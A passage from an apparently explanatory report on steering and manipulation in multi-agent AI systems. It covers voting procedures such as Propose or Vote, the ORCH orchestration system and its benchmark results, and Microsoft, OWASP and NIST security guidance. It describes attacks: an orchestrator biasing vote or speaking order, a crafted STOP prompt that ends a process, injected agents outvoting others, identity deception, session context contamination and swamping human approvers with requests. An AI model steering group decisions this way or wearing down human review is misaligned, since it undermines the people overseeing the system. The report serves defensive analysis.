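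There are ways around the theorem, but each has a limitation. In a vote between two options, honest voting is each agent's best strategy, but someone has to choose the two options. Drawing one ballot at random and following it also makes honesty the best strategy, but in the compromise group the patch would win only one time in nine, although it beats both alternatives. If the options lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, the program can ask each agent for its ideal number and take the median. An agent below the median can then change the result only by overstating its number, which moves the result further from what it wants. The reverse holds for an agent above the median.

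### Propose or Vote

Even with sealed ballots, whoever writes the options has a lot of power. *Propose or Vote* (Gersbach, 2025) gives that power to the voters. Each agent first chooses between making a proposal and keeping its vote. The procedure then picks two of the proposals at random, and only the agents that kept their votes choose between them. If just one agent proposes, its proposal passes without a vote. If nobody proposes, the procedure picks one agent's ideal outcome at random, and if everyone does, it picks one of the proposals at random.

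In the earlier example, nine agents had to decide how much of an update to undo, from 0 to 10. The median agent wanted 5, but an orchestrator that controlled the only proposal could get almost 8 when the default was 2. Under Propose or Vote, suppose the only proposer is an agent that wants 7. The median agent then has a reason to propose 5. That leaves seven agents with votes, and the four who want less than 5 all prefer 5 to 7, so 5 wins at least 4–3. If the median agent is already proposing 5, the agent that wants 7 gains nothing by proposing 7, because it would lose the same vote.

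Gersbach proves that, with an odd number of agents, there is an equilibrium in which only the median agent makes a proposal, and it proposes its ideal option. The group gets the Condorcet winner without an orchestrator having to choose the options. The simple version of the procedure may also have equilibria with three or more proposers, which he rules out only under further conditions.

An even number of agents can produce a much worse result. In Gersbach's example, shifted onto the 0–10 scale, four agents want 1, 2, 8 and 9, and each agent's loss is its squared distance from the final plan. The agents that want 1 and 9 propose those plans, the other two split their votes, and a coin flip decides. The agent that wants 1 expects a loss of 32. If it withdrew, 9 would pass automatically and its loss would be 64. The agent that wants 2 expects a loss of 25 if it votes and at least 32.7 if it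 proposes. No agent has a reason to change, so the final plan is either 1 or 9.

Gersbach's remedy adds an artificial voter, with a randomly drawn ideal, whenever the number of agents is even. It also puts all the proposals through a series of votes in random order, instead of only two. With an odd total, the only equilibrium is then that the median agent proposes its ideal. The orchestrator must not control any of these random draws, including the artificial voter's ideal.

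The proofs assume that the options lie on one line, that each agent prefers plans closer to its ideal, and that everyone knows how the group's ideals are spread. They also assume that agents think strategically about whether to propose, which language models may not do. If all nine try to help by making proposals, the result is a lottery among their plans. If the only agent to propose is an extreme one, its plan passes unopposed. Gersbach doesn't know of any real institution that uses the procedure.

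Propose or Vote is meant for groups without a central authority. If a company trusts a program to count votes and the options lie on a single line, it can just take the median of the agents' sealed numbers, which gives 5.

### An orchestrator with fixed rules

A developer can also replace the orchestrator's discretion with fixed rules. In Zhou and Chan's system, ORCH, one model splits each question into three parts, three agents analyse one part each, and a final model merges their analyses into an answer. The steps, the assignment of agents and the handling of ties are the same every time, so no orchestrator can choose the speaking order or stop the process early.

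Zhou and Chan compared ORCH with a majority vote among the same three models, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-chat and Grok 2, using 300 questions from each benchmark:

| Benchmark | ORCH | Majority vote | Best single model |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 81.3% | 74.0% | 76.7% |
| MMLU-Pro | 73.3% | 50.7% | 55.7% |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 94.0% | 39.7% | 44.0% |

ORCH cost about three times as much as the vote and took roughly four to six times as long. The comparison doesn't show that merging is better than voting, because ORCH's agents wrote analyses of about 500 words, while the voting models returned only an answer.

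The fixed rules also leave two important choices to language models. The first model writes the three sub-questions, which gives it some control over the agenda. The merging model can pick an answer that none of the agents gave, so a compromised merging model could override them. Zhou and Chan tested the system's accuracy but not its resistance to steering. To limit steering, a developer would have to write the sub-questions in advance and have a program count the agents' answers, which might reduce accuracy.

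An optional version of the system uses each model's past accuracy, speed, cost and reliability to decide which one splits the question and which one merges the analyses. Accuracy rose to 82.0% on MMLU and 75.3% on MMLU-Pro, but neither gain was statistically significant. This version requires feedback on whether earlier answers were right, and whoever supplies that feedback can influence which model gets the most powerful role.

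A fixed rule can also be biased, for example if its author chose a speaking order that usually favours patches. But a fixed rule makes the replay test simpler, because the company can compare the declared rule directly with alternatives, without guessing how the orchestrator would have behaved.

### Which defences researchers have tested

Researchers have tested several measures that could limit steering, but mostly against other problems. These include prompts that make a strong agent less agreeable, full disclosure of facts in the first round, corrective agents and cautious stopping rules. None of the experiments included an orchestrator that was trying to get a particular result and could adapt to the defence.

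The replay test, sealed answers followed by a random draw, and the comparison of randomly assigned orchestrators are proposals. They are based on simple probability and experimental findings about order, but their error rates in working systems are unknown. A useful trial would give a compromised orchestrator a secret target and control over only one part of the procedure. Researchers could then add one defence at a time and measure how often the group still reached the target.

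### What security guidance covers

Microsoft's guidance comes closest to describing steering. The April 2025 version of *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, by Bryan, Severi and colleagues, lists "agent flow manipulation" as a failure specific to agents. An attacker who compromises part of the system might end its work early, redirect it, or change the order of actions to influence the outcome. In the paper's example, a crafted prompt makes an agent end its message with the word STOP, which the software treats as a command to end the process.

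In another example from Bryan and colleagues, an attacker adds ten agents to a system that decides by consensus and tells them all to vote the same way. In the server case, the ten newcomers would outvote the original nine. Bryan and colleagues recommend a unique identity for each agent, a log of which component did what, and fixed controls on the flow of work. They also warn that information about where data came from can get lost as agents pass the data on. None of their examples includes an orchestrator that uses its normal authority to choose the order of votes or speakers.

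Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* (2026) adds seven types of failure, drawing on a year of attacks that the company's own testers ran against deployed systems. In one, a compromised agent deceives the orchestrator about its own identity or permissions. Another, "session context contamination", is closer to the effect of speaking order. An attacker introduces material early in a session that biases later reasoning, although no single step looks wrong. The testers found this hard to detect without analysing whole sessions, which most systems couldn't do.

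For high-risk uses, Microsoft recommends that every message between agents carry proof of who sent it. It also recommends that systems track where the material in an agent's context came from. Both measures would help a reviewer reconstruct a discussion, but an orchestrator with a valid identity could still place a genuine message where it favours the outcome the orchestrator wants.

Defences that pass disputed decisions to a person can fail. In the same tests, Microsoft's testers exploited weaknesses in human approval more consistently than any other type of failure, for example by sending so many requests that people stopped reading them carefully. Microsoft advises developers to base the description of a request on the actions the system will take, not on the agent's account of them. It also recommends stricter approval for actions that are hard to reverse. For a disputed vote, the person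 should likewise see the agents' original answers as well as the orchestrator's summary.

OWASP (2025), a foundation that publishes widely used lists of software risks, includes insecure communication between agents and rogue agents in its top ten for agentic applications. Velida's *Preventing Insecure Inter-Agent Communication in AI Agents* quotes OWASP's advice that developers should sign messages, verify both sides of a connection and prevent attackers from reusing old messages. OWASP also advises them to avoid predictable communication schedules, so that someone who watches the traffic can't work out which agent does what. Avoiding such schedules might make speaking orders less predictable, but it is meant to keep agents' roles secret, and an orchestrator could still choose an irregular order that favours the patch.

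The US standards agency, NIST, is developing security controls for systems with several agents. Its *SP 800-53 Control Overlays for Super Intelligence Systems COSIS*, updated in October 2026, lists these as one of five sets in development. So far the project has released a concept paper and a draft outline for a different set, on predictive AI.

Most of this guidance would give investigators a better record of what happened. RAND's *Requiring Strong Authentication, Signed Data Exchange, and Integrity Checks*, for example, repeats a consultancy's advice to log who did what and when. To investigate steering, a company also needs a record of the random draws and the choices the orchestrator rejected, including the agents it could have called on, the options it dropped and the runs it abandoned. Without these, a reviewer can confirm that each message is genuine but can't rerun the decision with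 the choices available at the time.
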